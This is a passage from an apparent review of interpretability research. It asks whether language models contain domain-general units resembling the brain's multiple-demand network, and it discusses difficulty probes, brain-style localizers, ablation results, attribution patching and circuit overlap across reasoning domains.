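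Models therefore probably use somewhat more depth for some hard tokens, although averages over a whole answer hide this. That creates another problem for localizers. If a model has settled an easy problem by layer 20 but not a hard one, a contrast at that layer compares two stages of the same process. Units involved in both problems, but at different layers, could look as if they respond only to the hard one.

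### Encoding difficulty and exerting effort

A model's activations contain a good deal of information about how hard a problem is. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tested 60 models with linear probes, which here predict difficulty from a weighted sum of the activations. The probes used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For the best model, their predictions correlated at 0.88 with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, as measured by how many students solved them. The correlation was 0.81 for programming problems.

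This information carries over between some kinds of content. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that a probe trained on problems in one language worked well in others. In *DyCon* (2026), a predictor trained only on mathematics also worked reasonably well on common-sense and science questions, though it improved when trained on other subjects too. Units that carry this information could easily pass a test that compares their activity on hard and easy problems.

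But a model can represent a problem as hard without doing anything extra to solve it, just as a person can tell that a crossword is hard without attempting it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple formula based on the words in a problem predicted human difficulty with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for probes of the activations. The probes may therefore be detecting largely the topic or style of a question.

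The probes were also much worse at predicting how often the model itself would succeed (0.40 to 0.64). For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the researchers raised its reasoning setting, because its performance depended more on what it went on to write. If the activations before the first word mainly reflected the model's own effort, they should correlate more closely with its own difficulties than with students'.

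Lugoloobi and Russell also changed the activations of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, along the direction their probe had found. Accuracy improved when they made problems look easier and mostly fell when they made them look harder. If the direction represented effort, making problems look harder should have helped the model on hard ones. The model also wrote less when problems looked easier, and in one example it stopped repeating a meaningless word and solved the problem. The change may only have corrected a tendency to get stuck, so we can conclude little from it about effort in larger models. But it does show that activity that rises with difficulty can be unhelpful.

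A probe also finds a direction, which can draw on thousands of units that each carry a little of the information. Removing any one of them might have no noticeable effect. A probe can therefore predict difficulty accurately even if the model has no domain-general units.

### A general factor without shared units

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so factor analysis of their scores tends to produce a large general factor. This factor describes differences between models, so it does not show that different tasks share a mechanism, such as a set of domain-general units, within a single model.

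Imagine three models that each use completely separate units for arithmetic, grammar and physical reasoning. Larger models have more units of every kind, and their scores are as follows:

| Model | Arithmetic | Grammar | Physical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Medium | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Large | 80 | 90 | 85 |

The scores on any two tests correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the differences between the models. But removing the arithmetic units from the large model would leave its grammar score at 90. Size causes the correlation here, and more or better training data could do the same. Real models differ in both size and training data. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 models and found that those with more layers generally scored higher, even after allowing for other measures of scale. Tests that draw on partly overlapping processes could also produce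 a general factor, as Thomson argued for human test scores.

Shared units could also exist without producing a general factor. If every model had an equally effective set of them, they would not contribute to the differences between models' scores that factor analysis relies on.

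## Do the tests used on brains find such units in language models?

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) adapted three brain localizers to language models, one each for the language, MD and theory of mind networks. The language localizer worked in every model they tested, but they reported the expected result for the MD localizer in only three of 10. A larger follow-up study found no sign that the units the MD localizer selects have a special role.

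### The language localizer

The procedure for language has five steps:

1. Give the model 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords, cutting each item to at most 12 tokens.
2. Record every residual-stream value as it leaves each layer, at the last token of the item.
3. For each of these units, calculate a *t*-value, which measures how reliably its activation is higher for sentences than for nonwords.
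4. Select the 1% of units with the highest *t*-values.
5. Ablate these units and test the model's language abilities, then do the same with an equal number of units drawn at random from the rest.

The *t*-value is

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *m* is the unit's mean activation in each condition, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of items. The formula favours consistent differences over large ones. With 240 items per condition, a unit whose means differ by 0.4 and whose standard deviation is 0.25 gets a *t*-value of 17.5. A unit whose means differ by 2 but whose standard deviation is 5 gets only 4.4. Neither figure measures how much the unit affects what the model writes, which is why the ablation in step 5 is necessary.

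Ablating language units greatly impaired the models' language. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested 10 models on three benchmarks, including BLiMP, which checks whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The average score fell from 73.3 to 44.8 without the top 1% of language units, but only to 70.9 without a random 1%. Removing just 0.125% of the units was enough to cause clear damage. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", the damaged Falcon-7B produced "SomeSReadWhenISearchSome". The selected units also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic or computer code, as the human language network does.

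The match with the brain is incomplete, though. People with severe damage to the language network can often still reason, but a language model receives every problem as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units cannot process the question, so it fails at any task posed in words. Their result shows that the localizer finds units the models need for language, but it does not show that these units serve only language.

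### Hard sums and easy sums

The arithmetic localizer for people contrasts hard sums such as 18 + 5 with easy ones such as 4 + 2. AlKhamissi and colleagues made both conditions somewhat harder for the models. They generated 100 hard problems, which add or subtract two numbers between 100 and 200, and 100 easy ones with numbers between 1 and 20. They also averaged each unit's activation over all the tokens in a problem instead of using only the last one.

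This contrast may pick out units that have little to do with effort. The published examples include the answer, as in "Solve 151 + 192? Answer: 343", so the model can process the item without working anything out. The hard problems also contain larger numbers, and models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Llama-3 treats a number of up to three digits as one token, while Gemma-2 uses a separate token for each digit (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*). In a model like Gemma-2, digits make up a larger share of the tokens in a hard problem than in an easy one, so a unit that simply responds to digits would have a higher average on the hard problems.

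AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the selected units with 4,914 multiple-choice questions from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. If the units functioned like an MD network, removing them should reduce performance more on harder questions. They reported this pattern in three models: Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct. The pattern was less clear in the other seven.

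Their published scores support this conclusion only weakly. The following table shows how many percentage points each of the three models lost when the researchers removed its MD units.

| Model | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 14.0 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | −2.8 (a gain) | 7.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
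| Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct | 4.4 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

In all three models, removing the MD units lowered performance more on average than removing random units. But the drop did not grow steadily with difficulty in any model, and in Phi-3.5 it shrank.

Guessing complicates the comparison because each question has four options, so a model that has lost all its ability should still score about 25%. Before any ablation, Phi-3.5 scored 52% at level 1 and 32% at level 5, so its score had much further to fall on the easy questions. As a share of its advantage over guessing, its loss was 51% at level 1 and 66% at level 5, though only 42% at level 3. By that measure, the result looks more like the expected pattern. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat scored only 25% at level 1 when intact, which is already chance level, so its apparent jump between levels 1 and 2 means little.

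Two of the other models, Falcon-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, also scored close to 25% overall before ablation, too low to have shown the pattern. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored high enough to show it, but its average score fell by 9.0 points without the MD units and by 9.4 without randomly chosen units, which suggests that the MD units had no special importance in that model.

AlKhamissi and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, used only one benchmark each for the MD and theory of mind networks, and removed only the top 1% of units, which may not be the right percentage. They also took their localizers from brain research instead of designing them for models. A more important limit for the search for domain-general units is that the MD localizer and benchmark both used mathematics, so even a perfect result could have come from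 units that serve only mathematics.

### When the control units do as much harm

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the search on a larger scale in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters: 11 language models and five vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. They used the same arithmetic and belief localizers as before, with 10 stories per condition in the belief localizer.

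The researchers set the activation of the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing a random 1%, drawn 15 times for each model, and the bottom 1%, which they describe as the least active units. They tested the arithmetic units on MATH and on two benchmarks that combine pictures with questions, and the belief units on three benchmarks about false beliefs.

Removing the top units did not reduce scores significantly more than removing the control units on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, removing the bottom units reduced scores significantly more than removing either the top or the random units.

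The bottom units may have been a second set of difficulty-sensitive units rather than a neutral control, which would make the result for them less strange. Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by *t*-value and took the lowest. A unit that does not distinguish hard from easy problems has a *t*-value near zero, while the lowest values are strongly negative and belong to units whose activation reliably falls on hard problems. Since the sign of a residual-stream value has no fixed meaning, such a unit could be just as involved in difficult arithmetic as one whose activation rises.

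The comparison with random units does not have this problem, and it is stronger evidence against the localizer. If the top units did most of the extra computation for hard problems, removing them should reduce performance more than removing randomly chosen units.

However, the scoring method could have hidden a real difference. AlKhamissi's group compared the probabilities a model gave the possible answers. Jamaa and colleagues asked the model to generate the letter of its choice, which also tests whether it can still follow the instruction. If ablation of any kind disrupts that ability, all three sets of units will appear to matter for mathematics.

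The researchers also found that removing the units from the arithmetic localizer lowered accuracy on all three belief benchmarks more than removing the units from the belief localizer did. They took this as further reason to doubt that the method can separate the two abilities.

### Grammar and social reasoning

Localizers have worked better for narrower abilities. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP to look for grammar units in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Each phenomenon has 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The researchers ignored the sign of each activation, so a value of −3 counted as stronger than −1.

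They first checked whether the localizer selected the same units when run on different sentences. When they split the sentences for a phenomenon in half, the units selected from each half overlapped by 63% to 95% on average, depending on the phenomenon. When they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to about 1%. Quirks of the sentence templates, or a few units with unusually large activations, are therefore unlikely to explain the agreement between the halves.

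They then used half of the sentences to locate the units, removed those units, and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points when they removed random units. The drop ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B to 0.8 in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Removing the units did not cause a larger drop for phenomena whose units were more consistent. A localizer can thus select the same units every time without selecting the ones that affect accuracy most.

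Some of the selected units were shared between grammatical phenomena. Agreement, for example, holds between a subject and its verb ("keys are"), a determiner and its noun ("these keys"), and a pronoun and the word it refers to ("the girl ... herself"). These kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their top units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other kinds of grammar. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, and the highest count for any unit was 52. Since the test found no unit common to all the grammatical phenomena, it would be surprising if it easily found units shared by arithmetic, memory and logic.

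Social reasoning is a harder test because its tasks are less alike. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use the same units for theory of mind as for pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. They replaced the 20 original stories with 1,400 new items modelled on those from brain studies. The new items covered false beliefs and desires, deceptive or ironic remarks, economic games, and moral decisions. They tested 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

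They also improved the control by choosing the units with *t*-values closest to zero, which least distinguish the two conditions, instead of those with the lowest *t*-values. For some localizers, they required a unit to pass every comparison between a target and a control condition separately, much as Assem and colleagues did when they mapped the MD network.

Averaged over all models and localizers, removing the selected units harmed both theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning slightly more than removing the control units did. A model that scored 70% on theory of mind tasks would fall to an estimated score of about 64.5% without the selected units and about 66% without the control units, so most of the damage came from removing that many units, regardless of which ones.

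Only three of the eight localizers clearly did more harm than their controls on both kinds of task, and the evidence for one of them was marginal. The most effective localizer used economic games. Both of its conditions used the same story, for example about a player who rejects an offer of one euro because a glitch has changed it. The question in one condition was about what the player believed about the offer, and the question in the other was about how much money the player now had. Using the same story removes differences in vocabulary and plot that a model might pick up. However, the units this localizer found also mattered for the general language benchmarks, so they were not purely social.

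Units chosen by the stricter rule, which required them to pass every comparison, did no more harm than units chosen by pooling the conditions. This is only indirect evidence about an MD localizer, because the comparisons all concerned social reasoning rather than a mix of unlike domains.

### Why might the arithmetic localizer fail?

The models may have no units that serve the same function as the MD network. If so, searches with better stimuli, other ways of choosing units or other kinds of unit should also fail. The two MD studies cannot establish that such units are absent, because they used only one contrast, one way of ranking units and one kind of unit.

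A second possibility is that the contrast is too narrow. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. If the narrow contrast is the problem, removing units that respond to difficulty in all of these tasks should cause widespread harm, even though removing units chosen with addition and subtraction does not.

More tasks will help only if each one varies difficulty without changing much else. For addition, researchers could compare 47 + 38, which requires carrying, with 42 + 37, which does not. Both problems have two-digit numbers and a two-digit answer. For reasoning, they could give the same statements about who is taller than whom, in order or shuffled. They would also need to leave out the answer and record activity just before the model gives its own, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with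 a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) instead contrasted multi-step arithmetic with questions about stories, which changes the content as well as the difficulty.

Activation may also be a poor guide to importance. A unit that affects every answer may respond equally to hard and easy problems, and comparing the two would then miss it. If this is the problem, researchers should be able to find such units by choosing them for their effect on the model's output.

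*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, a 2026 audit, looked for neurons specific to English or Chinese in 17 models. It ranked neurons by activation multiplied by an estimate of how strongly a small change would affect the output. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons did not clearly hurt either language more in 12 of them. A different measure of importance reversed this asymmetry. Choosing units by estimated effect therefore does not fully solve the problem, because different estimates can select different units.

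Hanna and colleagues warn that zero ablation can also mislead, because the abnormal state it creates may itself lower accuracy. This could explain why ablating random units sometimes lowered accuracy as much as ablating selected ones. The grammar results held up when Kryvosheieva and colleagues used mean ablation instead, but neither MD study reported such a check.

Finally, both MD studies may have measured the wrong kind of unit. They used individual residual-stream values, but a model could represent something as a direction spread across all of them. Suppose that in LLaMA-3-8B, which has 4,096 values per layer, a hard problem moves the stream by 3.2 along a direction to which every value contributes equally. Each value then changes by only 0.05 (3.2/√4,096). Setting 1% of the values to zero would remove about 1% of the signal, while removing the direction would remove all of it.

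Some evidence suggests that reasoning can depend on such directions. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) looked for small sets of directions that support logic in Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B. Removing these directions destroyed the models' logical ability but left other abilities largely intact, and keeping only these directions did the reverse. Two directions were enough in the middle layers. This supports the idea that individual residual-stream values are the wrong place to look, but the directions were specific to logic, so they are not a counterpart to the MD network. Another option is to test smaller components, such as the feed-forward neurons that Han and colleagues studied.

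These explanations can be true together. For instance, a narrow contrast could select units that respond to large numbers, while the computation that matters is spread over directions that can't be seen in any single unit. An experiment that changed only one part of the method could then fail to find shared machinery for hard problems even if the models had it.

### Could arithmetic units that matter for beliefs be general?

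A domain-general unit should matter outside the domain in which researchers found it. If the arithmetic localizer had picked out part of an MD-like system, we would expect disrupting those units to do some harm to demanding belief tasks. Jamaa and colleagues found that disrupting them did harm belief tasks, but treated this as a failure of the localizer.

The comparison with the belief units is inconclusive because the belief localizer may miss the units that models use to solve these tasks. The localizer contrasts stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, so anything both kinds of story require will largely cancel out.

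Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found that the two do share important machinery. They used three kinds of problem in which a record may or may not match the present state of the world:

- Alice sees a food truck on one street and leaves before it moves to another. Where will she look for it?
- A photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. Where does the picture show it?
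- A Python program makes a copy of a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

Each case has a matching version in which the record is up to date. Alice sees the truck move, the photographer takes the picture afterwards, or the program gives the list a second name instead of copying it, so any change appears under both names.

The researchers took the output of one attention head at a time from one version, inserted it into the other, and measured how far this moved the model towards the other answer. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the effects of the 1,920 heads on belief problems correlated at 0.76 with their effects on photograph problems and at 0.87 with their effects on code. The researchers then changed the outputs of 22 heads that matter for beliefs, using the average difference between outdated and up-to-date photographs. This shifted the model's answers about beliefs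 at least as much as the difference measured on belief problems did.

The sharing was only partial. On code problems, a change taken from belief stories had 36% of the effect of one taken from code. The problems were also simple, with two possible answers each. Still, the result may explain why the units from the belief localizer did comparatively little harm. The localizer may cancel out a shared process that the model relies on and keep less important differences between stories about people and stories about objects.

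Tsvilodub and colleagues found a related overlap when they removed the social units from 13 of their models and tested entity tracking, in which a model must report what is in each of several boxes. For most localizers, the removal hurt performance on this task more than on any other they tested, including theory of mind. Performance on verbal analogies fell less or showed a different pattern. These units may therefore help the model keep track of who or what is where, which both the box task and false-belief stories require.

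Neither result shows that the arithmetic units are domain-general. The heads that Sahin and colleagues studied are domain-general because they serve different domains, but that does not mean they resemble the multiple-demand network. They detect whether a record is out of date, which addition does not require, and nobody has tested whether they respond more strongly to harder problems.

Removing arithmetic units might also lower scores on belief tasks for simpler reasons. The units might help the model read any prompt, or removing them might change which answer it tends to choose. The second effect was large in Phi-3.5. When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed its belief units, accuracy fell from 51% to 18% on false-belief questions but rose from 86% to 98% on true-belief questions. Removing random units had nearly the same effect. The damaged model may have favoured the object's current location,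 which is the right answer only when the character saw the object move. Jamaa and colleagues used only the false-belief questions from this benchmark, so they could not have detected such a shift.

A decisive control would be a set of units that do not respond to difficulty but matter just as much to the model in general. Researchers could choose them so that removing them harms the model's prediction of ordinary text as much as removing the difficulty-responsive units does. They would then remove each set and compare how the model does on easy and hard arithmetic and on easy and hard questions about true and false beliefs, all in the same format.

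Suppose removing the arithmetic units lowers accuracy on hard belief questions from 80% to 60%. If removing the control units lowers it just as much, the loss reflects general damage. If removing the control units lowers it only to 75%, and removing either set barely changes accuracy on easy questions, the arithmetic units probably do something that hard problems in both domains need. Adding memory and logic tasks would then show whether hard problems in those domains need it too.

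## Do different kinds of reasoning rely on the same neurons in a language model?

Han and colleagues report that the neurons with the largest effect on one kind of reasoning usually have little effect on the others. They chose feed-forward neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answer, whereas the brain localizers selected units that respond strongly to a task. Removing the units selected by the localizers often did no more harm than removing random ones.

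The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning, nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. Nine of the formal reasoning tasks involved arithmetic, four involved logic, and seven involved code or simple algorithms, such as sorting numbers.

### Scoring neurons by their effect on the answer

Every task consists of minimal pairs, which are nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. In a physical pair, someone drops either a hollow rubber duck or a heavy iron chain into water, and the model must predict whether it floats or sinks. In a social pair, Ali has just won or lost a competition, and the model must predict how Ali feels. The researchers kept only the pairs for which a model answered both problems correctly, and left out any task on which it did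 so for fewer than 60% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Replacing each neuron's activation in turn would measure its contribution directly, but Mistral-Small, the smallest of the six models, has 1,310,720 neurons, so this would take more than a million runs for every pair. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to find important connections between a model's components. It needs one run on each problem and one backward pass, a calculation that gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in every activation. The score of neuron *j* is

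*s*ⱼ = (*a*ⱼ − *a*′ⱼ) × ∂*L*/∂*a*ⱼ

Here *a*ⱼ is the neuron's activation on the original problem and *a*′ⱼ its activation on the alternative. *L* measures how far the model prefers the right answer to the other one, for instance the score for 101 minus the score for 102. The last term, the gradient, is the change in *L* per unit of a very small change in the activation. Three invented neurons show how the parts combine:

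| Neuron | Activation on 86 + 15 | Activation on 86 + 16 | Difference | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Replacing the activation of neuron A should reduce the lead of 101 over 102 by about 0.4. Neuron B's activation differs between the two problems, but changing it slightly would not affect the answer. Neuron C affects the answer, but its activation is the same on both problems, so swapping it would change nothing. Han and colleagues calculated the scores at the last token before the answer, added them up over all the pairs in a task, and took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive totals.

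The estimate assumes that the effect of changing an activation is proportional to the size of the change. Syed and colleagues checked this on one task in a small model, where they could also carry out the real replacements. The estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the real effects (*R*² = 0.27), but they were still useful for ranking connections. On two of three tasks, they were more accurate than a much slower method at identifying the connections that earlier researchers had found by hand.

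*AtP* (2024) describes two ways the estimate can miss important components, one of which occurs when a component's positive and negative effects nearly cancel. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) recommends screening every component with the estimate, then correcting the scores that look unreliable. Han and colleagues checked their selected neurons by ablation. Ablation can show that a set of neurons matters less than its scores suggest, but it cannot find an important neuron that the estimate missed.

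### Four groups of tasks

The researchers measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both tasks' lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A computer program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone produced four groups that closely matched the four domains (0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match).

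In the ablation test, the researchers selected neurons using one task and replaced those neurons' activations while the model did another. For example, they might select neurons using a code task, then run the model on 132 − 129 while giving those neurons the activations they had on 130 − 129. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

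| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

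Formal reasoning dominates the averages because its 20 tasks make up 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight would lower the loss from 25.9 points to 19.1. Many of the formal tasks are also similar to each other. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks cover only four kinds of problem, each given once in digits and once in words, so part of the overlap comes from the same calculation in a different notation.

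The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Social tasks shared more neurons with one another than with other tasks, but the ablation results were not statistically significant. Replacing social neurons lowered scores by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points on tasks in other domains (*p* = 0.07). Replacing neurons from other domains lowered scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, which was not reliably less than 7.9 (*p* = 0.15). The nine social tasks may have little in common, since they cover topics as different as emotions, moral judgments and workplace roles. Only one concerns beliefs, and it does not use the usual false-belief stories. The model has to say whether Ali, who sees a candle inside the bakery, believes or doubts that the candle is there.

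The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Replacement gives the neurons values that point towards the wrong answer, which can do more harm than removing their information. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the activations of formal-reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting them to their mean lowered scores by only 8.0 points and setting them to zero by 6.2. The corresponding losses for physical reasoning were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points. In every case the losses were still larger within domains than across them, but the model could evidently solve most of the problems without these neurons. They carry information that can change its answer, but it seems to have other ways of solving the problems.

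Language neurons were the most selective, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a model could not process any question without its language units. The use of minimal pairs probably explains much of the difference, because they identify neurons that distinguish, for example, a singular from a plural, but miss neurons that contribute equally to processing both sentences.

To test whether the groups reflect the tasks' subject matter rather than how models solve them, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a small older model with 124 million parameters. It answered both problems correctly in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, because it usually gave the same answer to both. Its neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but barely separated those three from each other. The wording of the tasks alone therefore does not produce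 the four groups. However, attribution patching has little to measure when a model responds almost identically to both problems in a pair. The control cannot show whether the larger models' neurons do the reasoning or something else that a capable model also does.

The researchers also compared the prompts' meanings directly. Grouping the tasks by sentence similarity matched the four domains much less well (0.39) than grouping them by neurons. When the researchers controlled for sentence similarity, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons, but the effect was smaller than when they controlled for cruder measures based on single words.

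### How large is an overlap of 3%?

An overlap of 3% is far more than would be expected by chance, because each list contains so few of the model's neurons. In Mistral-Small, the top 0.1% is 1,311 neurons. If two tasks had unrelated lists, each neuron on the first would have a 0.1% chance of being on the second, so the lists would share about one neuron.

The reported percentages can be turned back into numbers of neurons. If each list has *n* neurons and two lists share *k* of them, the overlap is *J* = *k*/(2*n* − *k*), so

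*k* = 2*nJ*/(1 + *J*)

For Mistral-Small, Han and colleagues report an average overlap of 3.2% between tasks from different domains and 11.1% between tasks from the same domain. By this calculation, which uses these averages rather than counts from the study, two tasks from different domains share about 80 neurons, some 60 times as many as two unrelated lists would. Two tasks from the same domain share about 260, which is still only about a fifth of each task's top neurons.

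Unrelated lists are a weak standard of comparison, though, because some neurons are more likely than others to rank highly. The top neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the middle and later layers. If they all came from the same quarter of the network, chance would produce about five shared neurons instead of one. Some neurons also have unusually variable activations or a strong influence on the output, so they could rank highly for almost any task. A fairer comparison would use random neurons from the same layers with a similar range of activations. Even then, 80 shared neurons would not show that the tasks share a reasoning process, since every task also requires the model to read a prompt and choose an answer.

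The division between domains becomes less clear as the lists get longer. For comparison, the last column below gives the calculated overlap between unrelated lists.

| Neurons taken for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Overlap of unrelated lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
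| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

Han and colleagues point out that longer lists are bound to overlap more. This explains little of the change, because subtracting the overlap of unrelated lists from both figures in the last row raises the ratio only from 1.4 to about 1.5. The change fits better with their other explanation, that the neurons with the largest effects tend to be specialised while many with smaller effects serve several domains.

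Ablation gave a similar result in Qwen2.5-32B. Replacing the top 0.1% of neurons lowered scores by 18.3 points on tasks in the same domain and by 2.0 points on tasks in other domains. Replacing the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points, so the harm to other domains grew eightfold while the harm within the domain little more than doubled. Some of the extra harm may be general damage from disturbing about 88,000 neurons at once, which a comparison with random neurons would help to measure. Still, a search for neurons that serve many domains should probably extend beyond the top 0.1%.

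### Whole circuits and separate modules

Hanna and colleagues tried to find everything a model needs for a task, not just its most important neurons. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between attention heads and feed-forward parts that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. To test a circuit, they ran the model on one problem but gave every connection outside the circuit its value from an alternative problem. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

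*F* = (*m*_C − *m*₀)/(*m* − *m*₀)

Here *m* is how strongly the whole model favors the right answer, *m*_C is the same measure when only the circuit has the right inputs, and *m*₀ is the measure when no part of the model has them. If these were 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6, the faithfulness would be 1.2/1.4, or 0.86. The researchers added connections to the circuit, starting with those that had the largest estimated effects, until faithfulness reached 0.85.

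The study tested five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested whether a model gets the form of language right, such as making a verb agree with its subject or giving the plural of an invented word. Five others tested whether it can use language, for example to keep track of which box holds an apple or to name the capital of France. The study calls the first group "formal", a label unrelated to formal reasoning such as arithmetic.

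The circuits overlapped only slightly. The median overlap was 0.15 between two tasks on the form of language, and 0.11 both between two tasks on its use and between tasks from different groups. The first figure is about 1.4 times the second, which coincidentally matches the ratio Han and colleagues found with their longest lists, although the two studies measured different things. Both studies found that the distinction between groups is weak once the sets include more than the most important parts.

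Overlap was higher for tasks with similar demands. Three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects had an average overlap of 0.27. But in Llama-3-8B, simple arithmetic did not overlap especially strongly with choosing a later year (as in completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18"), although both involve numbers.

Every circuit included the feed-forward parts of all the layers, which Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone" (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is another name for the feed-forward part). Removing the connections that all the circuits shared shrank the circuits by at least half, but reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. The backbone looks domain-general, but each feed-forward part contains thousands of neurons, and different tasks could use entirely different ones. Researchers also disagree about what these parts do.

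The two groups of tasks separated more clearly when the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between tasks on the form of language and 0.14 between tasks on its use, but between the groups it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. All these medians are low, although some circuits scored higher on closely related tasks, such as naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to. This test gives more weight to important connections, whereas a simple count treats them all equally. This may be why the test agrees better with the specialisation that Han and colleagues found among the neurons with the largest effects.

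In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided neurons into modules without choosing the modules' functions in advance. They recorded how strongly each feed-forward neuron in three Qwen2.5 models, of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, responded to varied texts. A program then sorted the neurons and texts together, so that each group of neurons responded strongly to its own group of texts. With 10 modules, one corresponded to programming and another to writing. With 20, these split into narrower modules, such as creative, formal and professional writing.

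This method cannot find domain-general neurons because it assigns each neuron to exactly one module. For example, a neuron with an average response of 2.0 to mathematics and 1.9 to code would end up in one module even though it responds almost equally to both. The program also favours modules of similar size, and the researchers rescale each neuron's responses around its own average, so a neuron that responds equally to every text contributes little. Yu and colleagues chose these rules because earlier studies had found sets of neurons that overlapped considerably. They did not ablate the modules, so the results show which neurons are active together, not which ones a task needs.

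*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* used a different grouping method and found less specialisation. It reports distinct clusters with different patterns of skills, but not the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems, and compares language models with the more distributed brains of birds and small mammals. How modular a model appears therefore depends partly on whether the method allows neurons to belong to several groups.

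### Does the formal-reasoning group correspond to the multiple-demand network?

Han and colleagues match their formal-reasoning tasks to the MD network because earlier brain studies had linked it to arithmetic, logic and code. They call their assignment of tasks to networks a hypothesis, since many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. The evidence is good for arithmetic and code, but the link to logic is uncertain because Kean and colleagues found no greater MD activity for harder if-then arguments.

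Even if every task engages the MD network in people, the group covers only part of what the network responds to. None of the tasks are spatial, and none require suppressing a habitual response. The group also has no easy and hard versions of the same task. The study includes sums with two numbers and sums with three, but treats them as separate tasks and does not compare how much each depends on a given set of neurons.

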